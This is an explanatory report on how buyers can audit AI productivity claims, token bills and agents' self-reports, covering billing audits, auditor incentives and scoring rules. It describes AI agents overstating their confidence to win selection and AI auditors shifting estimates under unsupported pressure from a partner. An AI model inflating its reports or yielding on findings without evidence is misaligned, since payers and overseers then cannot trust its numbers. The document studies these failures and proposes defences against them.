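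Occasionally an outside event determines who can use which model. On June 12, 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who lost access with 8,908 who had been using Opus 4.8 and kept it. The outcome was the share of proposed code changes merged into a project within seven days. Adjusted for the change in the comparison group, the first group's share was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the model may have had no effect.

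This doesn't contradict METR's figure of 1.8 times. More than 90 percent of changes were already being merged before Fable 5 came out, which left little room to improve, and a model could save its users hours without raising that share. The export ban supplied an excellent comparison group, but the outcome was close to a self-report because, in a sample of 2,019 changes, the programmers had approved 95 percent of the merges themselves, typically within half an hour.

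METR also considers assigning people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants could then no longer withhold individual tasks, but more people would refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

A buyer that hasn't introduced the agent yet can more easily measure how long the work takes without it. The retail chain could give the agent to half its offices, chosen at random, and to the rest three months later. It could then time the work in the offices that are waiting, and nobody would have to give up a tool they already rely on. Once every office has the agent, the chain will have to pay people to work the old way, and some will refuse.

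## Which audits work when the seller holds the evidence?

The retail chain can time its own bookkeepers, but it can't count the tokens behind an AI agent's answers, because only the company running the model sees how many it generated. The chain can't work out the count from the finished text either, since a model can write "Damascus" as two tokens or as four. An auditor has to calculate what the count should have been or get evidence that the seller can't change. The chain also has reason to doubt the result if the seller chose the auditor and pays the fee.

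### Testing token counts one answer at a time

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, devised a test based on averages. Some ways of splitting a text into tokens are much more likely than others, so an auditor who knows the model's next-token probabilities can estimate the average number of tokens it uses to write a given text. An honest operator's reported counts will vary around that average, while an operator that splits words to raise the bill will report counts that are too high on average.

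The audit has six steps:

1. Send the operator a randomly chosen prompt.
2. Record the answer and the number of tokens the operator reports for it.
3. Estimate how many tokens the model uses on average to write exactly that text.
4. Calculate the excess: *E* = reported tokens − estimated tokens.
5. Update a running score *M*, which starts at 1: new *M* = old *M* × (1 + *λE*).
6. Flag the operator if *M* exceeds 1/*α*. Otherwise, return to step 1.

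In step 3, the auditor uses the model's probabilities to generate the same text about seven times, blocking any token that would change the wording. Blocking makes some ways of splitting the text into tokens more common than normal, so the auditor weights the results to correct for this.

The auditor chooses *α*, the highest acceptable chance of flagging an honest operator, and *λ*, which sets how much each answer counts. If *α* is 0.05, *M* has to pass 20. With *λ* at 0.05 and a steady excess of 1.5 tokens, each answer multiplies *M* by 1.075:

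| Answers checked | *M* |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 8.8 |
| 41 | 19.4 |
| 42 | 20.9 |

The auditor flags the operator after 42 queries. Real excesses vary from answer to answer, which slows the test. If *E* alternated between 5.5 and −2.5, it would still average 1.5, but *M* would take more than 50 queries to pass 20.

*M* behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets part of it on each answer, winning when the reported count is too high. If the operator is honest, the bets are fair, so her chance of turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as *M* passes 20 and doesn't have to fix the number of queries in advance. But *λ* has to be small enough that an unusually low count can't make *M* negative.

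Artola Velasco and colleagues tried the test on simulated operators serving three small open models. They audited an honest operator 150 times for each model and never flagged it. They flagged dishonest operators, which added at most about three tokens per answer, after fewer than about 70 answers.

That is a very small fraud. The furniture importer pays $14 for 1.4 million tokens. If each answer were 500 tokens long, an extra 1.5 tokens per answer would cost her about four cents in total.

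The auditor can also run the test on old bills if customers saved the token sequences reported to them. The test could then catch earlier false counts even if the operator started counting honestly when it heard about the audit.

The test requires the model's token probabilities. Anyone can get these for an open-weight model, but the developer of a proprietary model would have to give an auditor access. Artola Velasco and colleagues expect that regulators may have to require this, and they point to a provision in the EU's AI Act that already lets authorities see the source code of high-risk systems when other checks fail. They haven't yet tested a commercial operator.

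The test also needs the text. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, point out that companies such as OpenAI charge customers for reasoning tokens but don't show them those tokens. With no text to compare, the auditor has to rely on what the operator reports. In May 2026, Hoque and colleagues reported that three published token audits, including this one, are unreliable when the operator supplies the evidence.

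### Evidence the seller can't change

A different pricing rule might remove the motive to miscount, but as long as bills depend on tokens, the payer needs a count that the operator can't edit. The simplest source is a third party that runs the same prompts on its own copy of the model. Suppose the operator bills for an average of 5,000 reasoning tokens on 200 prompts, and the copy averages 3,500 with the same settings. If the gap has a standard deviation of 4,000 tokens per prompt, the 95 percent margin of error on the average gap is about 550 tokens, so chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 1,500.

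The third party has to compare averages because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. Even with identical settings, chips can round numbers slightly differently, and one changed word can alter everything after it. Re-running also requires a copy of the model, which few companies would give an outsider.

Audits that use attested hardware let the operator keep the model. Some chips have a protected area where the machine's owner can't alter a running program unnoticed. The chip produces a signed statement identifying the program, and the payer checks the signature. If an approved program inside that area counts the tokens, the operator can't quietly add any. The payer then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the operator. Guo and colleagues estimate that this reduces performance by about 20 percent on Nvidia's H100 chip. Only certain Nvidia chips support this, so a company that runs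 its models on Google's or Amazon's chips would need an expensive redesign.

Guo and colleagues propose cryptographic proofs instead. The operator first publishes a commitment to its model, which reveals nothing about the model but would no longer match if the operator switched to another. For each answer, it also commits to the scores the model gave to the possible next tokens. When the auditor challenges an answer, the operator must prove how far those scores are from the ones the committed model would have produced for the same words. Rounding causes small differences even when the operator is honest, but using a cheaper model causes larger ones. The researchers treat padding the token count as a special case of running the wrong model, in which the extra steps add nothing to the answer.

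Proving every answer would be far too slow. The auditor therefore sends requests that look like any customer's and demands proofs for those alone. In a worked example, one answer in ten is dishonest, and the check recognizes only 1 percent of the dishonest ones. Each challenge then has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the operator. For a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once, the auditor needs:

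log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 queries

As with the retail chain's 200 checks, this number doesn't depend on how many answers the operator sells. For a service that handles billions of requests a day, 3,000 proofs would add very little work, and the prototype slowed the model by about 1 percent. However, catching an operator that cheated on one answer in a hundred would take about 30,000 queries, and an operator that could recognize the auditor's requests might never be caught.

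These methods check the company that runs the model, but the importer's $14 may pass through several companies. Her bookkeeping firm's software decides when to use a model, a broker picks a company to run it, and that company reports the tokens. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a broker could cheat using only genuine receipts. Suppose the software uses a model twice, once for $3 and once for 50 cents. The broker lists the $3 receipt twice and leaves out the other, so the importer pays $6 instead of $3.50. An auditor who checks each receipt and adds up the total will find nothing wrong.

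Their system, TokenProv, prevents this by giving several parties their own records:

1. The customer signs an authorization that limits the models, the number of calls (requests to a model) and the total cost.
2. At each handoff, the sender and the receiver both sign a record of the call, and both keep a copy.
3. The company running the model issues a receipt for the tokens, which it has to back with attested hardware or a cryptographic proof.
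4. The auditor matches every accepted call with exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill.

The company that ran the 50-cent call can send its record directly to the auditor, who will see that the receipt is missing from the bill. The customer keeps the authorization, the answer and the bill, so nobody can replace them later.

In tests, TokenProv with signed receipts added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request and left throughput at 94 to 107 percent of normal. A signature only shows who reported the count, and proving that the count is right takes longer. The company can postpone the proof until an audit because the receipt already fixes the data it has to prove. For a series of eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the delay from 1.2 seconds to about 9 milliseconds. The auditor rejected all 1,600 false bills that carried valid signatures.

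Each method requires the payer to trust something different:

| Evidence | What the payer has to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running on a separate copy | The third party, and that the copy is the same model | A second run of each sampled prompt |
| Attested hardware | The chip's maker and the approved program | About 20% of performance |
| Proofs for a random sample | That the operator can't recognize the auditor's requests | About 1% of performance |
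| Records signed at each handoff | That the parties don't all withhold the same record | 54–66 milliseconds per request |

These methods don't prevent overtreatment, since a correctly billed job may contain calls it didn't need, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't help much with the other lines on the importer's invoice. Attested hardware can prove that the model printed "level 4" or "resolved", but somebody still has to judge whether that output was right.

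### Who hires the auditor?

Companies often hire their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when they don't. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid an audit firm, which measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their license for false reports.

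Before the experiment, the regulator, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although taking the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. It changed four things:

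1. The researchers picked each factory's auditor by lot.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning, typically within ten days.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

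The researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some factories under the old system. There, 29 percent of readings were falsely reported as within the legal limit, and these clustered just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for factories in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from hiring more honest auditors. Six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than those in the old one, and the dirtiest had improved the most.

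The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every factory in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeated measurements give an auditor little reason to be honest if a reputation for leniency still wins clients, and random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for the work. So an outside auditor that an AI company can hire and replace has the same incentive to be lenient that auditors had under Gujarat's old system.

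Customers could set up a similar system for AI agents. Suppose 40 operators each pay $6,000 into a fund run by a trade association, which assigns auditors at random. At $5,000 per audit, the fund could pay for one audit of each operator and a second audit of eight. A second auditor can sample the same chimney ten days later, but an agent's finished job exists only in its records, so the association would have to require operators to keep the logs or have customers keep their own copies.

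### From a sample to the whole bill

An independent audit has little effect if the seller has to repay only the errors the auditor finds. There has been a long dispute over this in Medicare Advantage. Insurers earn more for members with more diagnoses, and the auditor checks whether medical records support the diagnoses for a sample of members.

Suppose a plan has 50,000 members, and an audit of 200 finds an average overpayment of $300. If the plan repays only what the audit found, it owes $60,000. If the government extrapolates by applying the average to every member, the plan owes $15 million. With a standard deviation of $1,000 per member, the true total is probably between $8 million and $22 million. A cautious government could demand only the $8 million, which is still more than a hundred times the $60,000.

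Auditors keep finding overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. In September 2026, the US health department's inspector general published audits of one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan, both of which had frequently exaggerated how sick their members were. The overpayments came to almost $180 million over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

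In 2023, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, issued a rule allowing it to extrapolate from such samples to a whole plan. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down on September 25, 2025, in a case brought by Humana, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The judge ruled on procedural grounds, objecting to how the agency had dropped the "fee-for-service adjuster", Becker's reports in *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule*.

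That adjuster corrects for honest error. The government calculates its payments to insurers from traditional Medicare records, which also contain unsupported diagnoses, so the adjuster would have reduced what a plan owes. It serves as a baseline, much like an AI model's error when nothing is at stake, but the adjuster can be worth billions of dollars to the company under audit.

According to the actuarial firm Milliman, the decision removed the basis for extrapolating audits of payments from 2018 onward and returned the agency to its 2012 standard. The government appealed. Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al* describes the case as affecting billions of dollars in possible repayments. The appeal was still pending on March 30, 2026, when the *Brief of Economists and Health Policy Scholars as Amicus Curiae* (2026) was filed in support of the government.

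CMS started again on November 16, 2026, when it proposed new changes to the audits, which it estimates could recover an average of about $9 billion for each year of payments. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) gives January 19, 2027, as the deadline for public comments. The changes are only proposed for now, so they don't restore the rule that the judge struck down.

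A private customer can avoid much of this trouble by agreeing on the audit method before the work begins. The retail chain could write into its contract that an outside bookkeeper will check 200 random jobs, that the average error in that sample applies to all 10,000 jobs, and that a job with no surviving records counts as zero hours saved. Without the last condition, an operator could improve its result by losing the logs of its worst jobs.

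An audit depends on accurate records, even when its findings are fully extrapolated. Medicare's auditors check a diagnosis against the doctor's note rather than examining the patient, so they would miss a condition that an AI scribe had overstated in the note.

### AI agents as auditors

Human auditors are expensive, so companies increasingly use one AI to check another, as Zendesk does with support conversations. An AI auditor doesn't depend on being rehired, but it may still change its findings when someone tells it they are wrong.

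In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had eight models play an auditor at an accounting firm, some at several levels of reasoning, for twelve versions in all. Each version had to estimate a reserve for a fictional manufacturer, such as the money it should set aside for customers who won't pay. In one case, the company had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million.

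After the model gave its estimate, it received a message saying that someone thought the figure was too high or too low and wanted it to reconsider, with no argument or new evidence. The objection came from the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm or the client's finance chief. Under auditing standards, the client's unsupported opinion is not evidence, so it should not change the estimate. The partner may legitimately question an estimate, but the model should change it only for a reason.

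In 9,050 trials, the models mostly resisted the client. When the finance chief called the estimate too high, no version of GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 ever lowered it. Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of trials, and the open model Qwen3.8 did in about a quarter.

The models were less firm with everyone else. The partner's objection significantly shifted the average estimate in nine of the twelve versions, and the colleague's and the outside reviewer's each did so in seven. The outside reviewer had no authority over the model, so Wang concludes that the models distinguish people with a stake in the result from people without one, rather than insiders from outsiders.

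When GPT-6 and Opus changed their estimates, they almost always moved toward the more cautious figure. Sonnet, Haiku and Google's Gemma 4 moved in whichever direction the partner wanted. On the same evidence, Sonnet's average estimate depended on whether the partner had called its first answer too low or too high. The difference was 51 percent of the gap between the company's figure and the audit team's, which would be about $560,000 on a gap of $1.1 million.

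Wang also tested hints of a reward for the auditor. In some messages, the partner mentioned that the model was the front-runner for a promotion, or the finance chief mentioned a job opening and praised the model's work. Compared with an irrelevant remark of similar length, these hints reduced the models' movement in the requested direction by an average of 5.8 percent of the gap. The models were also 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to someone senior and 59 points more likely to describe a threat to their independence.

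Praise may partly explain why the models yielded less often, since both hints were flattering and an earlier message approving of the model's work had a similar effect. The models were much better at spotting the client's job offer than the partner's hint. Opus never described the promotion as a threat.

Wang's experiment doesn't show that an operator can safely audit itself with AI, because the company under audit had to persuade an auditor that worked for somebody else. If the importer's bookkeeping firm runs the AI that checks the firm's invoices, the firm gives that AI its instructions, much as the partner did, and the models often deferred to the partner. The importer could also bias the result if she runs the auditor. If she keeps telling it that the hours saved look too high, she may get a lower number without having found an error.

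Wang suggests instructing the auditor to treat any unsupported objection, whoever makes it, as a request for evidence, and keeping a record of every objection. Nobody has yet tested whether the instruction works. Wang also recommends repeating the pressure test on each new version of a model, since two models from the same company can behave quite differently.

The experiment was narrow. Each model faced a single objection about a fictional client, whereas a real finance chief would also argue and send documents. Because there was no official correct estimate, the results show whether the models changed their estimates but not whether those estimates were right.

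In an earlier step of the study, GPT-6 Astra's first estimate was closer to the company's figure, by 70 percent of the gap, when the company's explanation came with a signed agreement, an approval memo and a schedule of later events than when it came alone. For most of the other versions, the shift was 20 to 58 percent. An auditor should respond this way to genuine documents, but a seller that controls the records can influence the auditor without pressure by choosing what it reads. An AI auditor therefore also needs records from the customer, the bank or another outside source.

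## Which payment rules make honest reporting pay?

The audit reform in Gujarat paid auditors more for accurate readings. A payer can also give an AI's operator a reason to report honestly, by making false reports expensive or by setting a price that false reports don't raise.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the seller of a support agent charges $0.99 for a conversation that it knows the agent didn't resolve, and the customer checks a random 2 percent of charges. On average, the false charge earns the seller:

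profit = *g* − *p* × *F*

Here *g* is the gain from the false report, *p* is the chance of a check, and *F* is what the seller pays if the check exposes it, including the refund. Lying stops being profitable when *F* is at least *g* ÷ *p*, which is $0.99 ÷ 0.02 = $49.50 in this case. If the customer could demand only a refund, the seller would still keep an average of 97 cents per false charge.

Honest sellers would also pay a penalty of fifty times the price when auditors make mistakes. A seller with 10,000 genuine resolutions a month charges $9,900 for them. If the customer checks 200 and the auditor wrongly rejects 5 percent of those, the seller pays ten penalties, or $495. Checking more charges makes the monthly amount steadier but doesn't reduce the average, because the penalty shrinks as the number of checks grows. Requiring a second reviewer to agree before any penalty applies would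 cut the average to about $25 if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, but they may not be, since both could misjudge the same ambiguous conversations.

The $49.50 penalty also deters only claims that are certain to fail. If a doubtful claim has a 10 percent chance of passing the check, the seller still gains about 10 cents on average by making it. To discourage claims that are more likely wrong than right, the customer has to double the penalty to $99. But then an honest seller that gets one claim in ten wrong loses a fifth of its revenue, and will probably raise its prices.

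No penalty is large enough when *p* is close to zero, because *g* ÷ *p* then has no useful limit. This can happen with services that have a model answer the same question several times, return the most common answer and charge for every attempt. Suppose the rule is to stop when one answer is three votes ahead. The model answers A three times in a row, so the provider should stop. Instead it runs four more attempts, which give B, A, B and A, and reports all seven in the order A, B, A, B, A, A, A, which makes every attempt look necessary. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a provider can reorder attempts like this while keeping its reports statistically indistinguishable from honest ones, so even the best audit of those reports can't reliably catch it.

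### Paying for accurate confidence

A penalty suits a claim that is either true or false. For a forecast such as "90 percent confident", the payer needs a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. One of the best known is the Brier score, here in a version where higher is better:

score = 1 − (*r* − *y*)²

The reported probability is *r*, and *y* is 1 if the work turns out to be right and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the importer's agent has a 70 percent chance of matching a batch of bills correctly:

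| Report | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

At $10 per point, the honest report earns $7.90 on average and the inflated one $7.50. The loss of 0.04 points is the square of the 0.2 overstatement, and understating by 0.2 would lose the same amount. The squaring is essential because, if the formula deducted the plain difference between *r* and *y*, the agent would average 0.58 for reporting 0.7 and 0.70 for reporting certainty, and would do best by always exaggerating.

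The rule also gives operators a reason to fix honest errors. For example, GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates of success on software repairs were 38 percentage points too high on average. An operator paid $10 per point of Brier score could subtract 38 percentage points from its agent's reports and earn about $1.44 more per job. It wouldn't have to retrain the model, and the payer wouldn't have to know why the estimates were too high.

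### Why a cutoff breaks the rule

That guarantee holds only if the score is all the operator earns from the report. Usually the report also decides something, such as whether the agent gets the job. Zhou and colleagues show that overstating by *d* to win selection then pays whenever:

*b* > *η* × *d*²

The benefit of being selected is *b*, and the weight on the score is *η*. If *η* is 1 and *b* is 0.05, an agent gains from any overstatement below about 0.22 that gets it selected. An agent that believes 0.65 but must report 0.70 to be selected would lose 0.0025 in score and gain 0.05 from selection.

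A heavier weight narrows the range in which exaggeration pays but never eliminates it, because the operator gets the full benefit on reaching the threshold, while a small exaggeration costs very little. Suppose the importer gives a job to the agent only if it reports at least 70 percent, and the operator makes $10 on each job. To deter an overstatement of ten points, the importer would need a weight of $10 ÷ 0.1², or $1,000. Deterring an overstatement of five points would take $4,000.

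The six-agent experiment penalized inaccurate confidence with a Brier score, which helps explain why about half of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. In a separate test with the same kind of score, Zhou and colleagues gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report, and 75.3 percent crossed. The models apparently exploited the rule more when the tool listed the payoffs, so the rule may work worse with agents that are better at arithmetic.

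### Taking the benefit back

The payer can fix this by deducting from the payment whatever the reporter gains from the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, worked out the general rule and illustrated it with a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in the park and renting a banquet hall. The weather forecaster she asks is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if she rents it.

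Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 50 percent, pays the forecaster $100 times his Brier score, and the kickback is $50. The forecaster believes the chance is 40 percent. If he reports that, he earns $76 on average. If he says 51 percent, his average payment for the forecast falls by only $1.21 and he collects the $50. But if the mayor deducts $50 whenever she rents the hall, lying leaves him $1.21 worse off. She doesn't have to reveal her cutoff in advance, as long as she promises to deduct whatever he gains from her decision.

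The forecaster might refuse these terms. With a $200 kickback and a 90 percent chance of rain, an honest forecast would earn him $91 and cost him $200. If he expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway, he does better by giving no forecast and taking the kickback. She would have to raise his pay to get any forecast, so Boutilier recommends choosing experts who have little at stake in the decision or whose interests match the decision maker's.

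Zhou and colleagues applied this compensated score to AI agents and also tested a version with an added charge for displacing others. Suppose only one place is available and the best rival reports 0.7. An agent that takes the place pays 0.7, the value the rival was expected to add, and receives 1 if its work succeeds. An agent with a true chance of 0.8 gains 0.1 on average. An agent with a true chance of 0.6 that exaggerates to get the place loses 0.1 on average, on top of the loss in its score. The charge deters small exaggerations much more strongly than the score does, because the loss it adds grows with the size of the gap rather than its square.

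They tested both rules on 200 search queries, again giving the models the payoff tool:

| Payment | Average distance from first belief | Crossed the cutoff | Same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated score | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Compensated score plus displacement charge | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both rules nearly eliminated the inflation. The simpler one reproduced the honest selection more often, perhaps because its payoffs are easier to follow. The displacement charge helped when agents misjudged their payoffs. In simulations with moderate errors, 18.6 percent of reports changed the selection under the simpler rule, compared with 11.2 percent with the charge. But the models were given a table of payoffs and had little left to work out, so the results don't show that either rule would restrain an agent that has only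 a description of the contract.

Both rules also need someone to check the outcomes, including those of agents that weren't selected. Wherever the mayor holds the ceremony, she will find out whether it rained. If the importer gives a job to her employee, she won't learn whether the agent would have done it correctly unless she also pays for the agent to attempt it.

Checking only some outcomes saves money but makes payments more variable. To keep the incentive the same, the payer divides each audited payment by the audit rate. At a 10 percent rate, a score worth $7.90 under full checking instead pays an average of $79 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. On the two tasks that Zhou and colleagues studied, this rate raised the variance of payments to 15.4 and 30.1 times the level with full checking, and in more than half the rounds nobody was audited. A large operator can average this out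 over thousands of jobs, but a small one might demand a higher price for the risk. The theory doesn't cover this effect because it assumes that agents care only about their average payoff.

### Benefits the payer can't see

The main weakness of compensated scoring is that the payer has to know every benefit the reporter gets from the number. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, both rules always reproduced the honest selection when the payer had the benefit exactly right. When the payer's figure was off by 5 percent, the simpler rule did so about 15 percent of the time, and the rule with the displacement charge did so 46.5 percent of the time. By the cutoff formula, if being selected is worth 1 and the payer deducts only 0.95, overstatements of up to 0.22 are profitable under the simpler rule.

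An operator's outside revenue is usually much less certain than that. The importer can deduct the $10 the bookkeeping firm makes on a job, but the firm may also advertise how many jobs its agent handles or show the figure to investors. If this publicity is worth another $2 per job and the score is worth $10 per point, overstatements of up to 45 points can still pay. Asking the firm what the publicity is worth wouldn't help much, since the firm could reduce the deduction by giving a low answer.

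Boutilier proves that when the decision maker is unsure of the expert's interest, no rule can guarantee honesty in general, but the harm is limited. If the mayor's estimate of the kickback could be $10 too low, the forecaster might shift his forecast by up to 32 points. But he would do so only to push it across her cutoff, and close to the cutoff she is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall, so a wrong decision there does her little harm. If she keeps the cutoff secret, he can't be sure how far he has to exaggerate, which reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it.

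### Charging by the character

A payer who can't measure the operator's motive to misreport may be able to remove it by paying for something the operator can't misreport. For example, "Damascus" has eight characters however the operator splits it into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that a bill that adds up token prices removes the operator's reason to misreport the split only if each token's price is the sum of fixed prices for its characters.

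Switching to a price per character needn't change the average bill if the operator multiplies its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. The importer pays $14 for 1.4 million tokens, or $10 per million. If a token averages four characters, the new price is $2.50 per million characters, and her 5.6 million characters still cost $14.

But the operator's costs still depend on tokens, so it loses money on text that needs unusually many of them. For one small Llama model with a 20 percent profit margin, about 8 percent of answers became unprofitable, and answers in languages other than English were especially likely to do so. An operator might then neglect customers who write in those languages, or it could charge more for some characters, which the proof allows.

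Charging by the character also keeps wordiness profitable, and it doesn't help with hidden reasoning, since the customer can't count those characters either.

### Letting a rival set the price

Extra reasoning can raise a bill even when the count is right. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents. One provider can answer with 70 percent accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or reason longer and reach 90 percent at a cost of $1. It adds a 25 percent markup to either cost. The long answer leaves the customer with 55 cents of value after paying, compared with $1.09 for the short one, but it earns the provider 25 cents instead of six. The only rival offers the customer even less value, so the provider sells her the long answer.

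The researchers propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality. The best offer wins, and the rival's offer determines what the customer pays. If both providers bid at cost, the first wins with its short version. The rival's best offer would leave the customer 50 cents better off, so the winner can charge 90 cents for an answer worth $1.40 to her. Extra thinking no longer raises the winner's profit.

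In this example, the auction raises the combined gain of customer and provider from 80 cents to $1.15, but the provider takes all of the increase and the customer ends up five cents worse off. She would do better with closer competition. Somebody also has to test the quality claimed in each bid.

*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a platform that runs a similar auction among providers that meet a quality standard. Each provider bids its cost, and the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. If a provider's cost is 40 cents and the next-lowest bid is 60 cents, it receives 60 cents. Bidding 50 wouldn't raise its pay, so it has no reason to exaggerate its cost. Its profit depends on the gap between its cost and the next-lowest bid, and in the tests the winner's margin ranged from 10 to 71 percent.

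### Equal profit on easy and hard jobs

When an AI rates the difficulty of jobs, the payer can set prices so that the operator earns the same profit at every rating. Suppose a level 2 job costs a bookkeeping firm $5 and sells for $15, while a level 4 job costs $25 and sells for $40. The firm earns $10 on the level 2 job and $15 on the level 4 job, so it gains by treating easy jobs as hard. If the level 4 job sold for $35, the firm would earn $10 on either one.

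Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that equal margins lead to honest treatment under certain conditions, including that the customer can verify which treatment she received. If the importer can't, the firm can do $5 of work, bill $35 and keep $30. The proof also assumes that a seller who earns the same either way will treat the customer honestly. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2013) argue in *How Distributional Preferences Shape Incentives on (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* that this assumption is misleading in such markets, because sellers may also care how much the customer ends up with. An AI seller instructed to be fair could depart from the theory for the same reason.

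Equal margins also require the payer to know the seller's costs, and AI costs change quickly. If the firm finds a way to do level 4 jobs for $15, its profit on them doubles to $20 and it again has an incentive to misreport.

Honest reports don't guarantee the customer a better deal. In *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, Hu and Lei (2023) model a single expert who sets his own prices. A monitor sometimes forces him to report truthfully. More monitoring makes his advice more believable, so he can charge more for it, and the customer generally gains nothing. If someone else sets the prices, equal margins with full disclosure produce the largest total benefit, though prices set too low can discourage the expert from revealing what he knows. The model has no competing sellers, who might pass some of the gain on to customers.

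### One price for every job

A fixed fee removes the reason to inflate difficulty, because the rating no longer affects the bill. If half the jobs cost the operator $5 and half cost $25, it could charge $15 for each and break even. But it would then earn $10 by giving a hard job the $5 treatment and lose $10 by doing it properly. A fixed fee therefore works only if the operator is liable for fixing failures and the importer can recognize them.

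Competition can also undermine a fixed fee. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe how a rival can offer to do only the easy jobs at a lower price, say $10. The firm with the fixed fee is left with the hard jobs and has to raise its price to $25. Customers then try the cheap seller first and, if it turns them away, pay for a second diagnosis.

A fixed fee also gives the customer less reason to make the job easier. If untidy records cost the importer nothing extra, she may stop sorting her supplier bills.

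### An estimator with nothing to sell

Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that the person who prescribes a drug doesn't profit from selling it. The importer could similarly have one firm rate the difficulty of her jobs and another do them. The first firm would get the same fee whatever rating it gave.

Using separate firms costs more because both have to read the same bills. Dulleck and Kerschbamer quote an earlier paper's observation that it is easier to repair a transmission while it is open than to put it back together and go elsewhere. The separation can also fail if the two firms do business with each other. A rating firm that depends on the bookkeeping firm for referrals has a reason to please it, just as the garages that passed too many cars had a reason to please their drivers.

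A flat fee gives the estimator no reason to be careful, either, but a scoring rule can help here. If the estimator gains nothing from the importer's decision, *b* is zero in the cutoff formula, and the estimator can't profit by exaggerating. The importer could ask it how likely the agent is to succeed at each job and pay it by plain Brier score, because there is no outside benefit to deduct.

An importer with one reconciliation a year might pay more for the second reading than it would save by preventing an inflated report. The retail chain would pay $30,000 for outside estimates on 10,000 jobs at $3 each, compared with an overcharge of about $200,000.

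## How far can regulators and safety reviewers rely on an AI developer's own numbers?

In 2026 METR, the evaluation group that ran several of the trials above, repeatedly checked Anthropic's claims that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. Each time it agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence too weak to prove it. A regulator who had only the company's published numbers would so far have reached the right conclusion about the overall risk, but without good evidence for it.

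High capability and productivity figures attract customers and investors to an AI developer, and Anthropic has filed papers with the US securities regulator to sell shares (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Low risk figures help a developer release models and avoid restrictions.

A developer may want the same figure to be high in its sales material and lower in its risk report. If AI doubles the speed of a company's research, that is good advertising for the AI, but it worries a safety reviewer because more capable models will arrive sooner and leave less time for testing.

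### From staff survey to safety argument

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers (Anthropic, 2025). On average they reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work and being 50 percent more productive as a result. They recalled using it in 28 percent of their work a year earlier, with a 20 percent productivity gain.

Employees gave the earlier figures from memory, since they answered for both dates in the same survey. The first question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was the employee's name, so employees were not anonymous when they told their employer how useful its product was. They reported how much of their work involved AI by choosing from bands 20 percentage points wide. If the analysts used the middle of each band, a rise from 19 to 21 percent would count as a 20-point increase.

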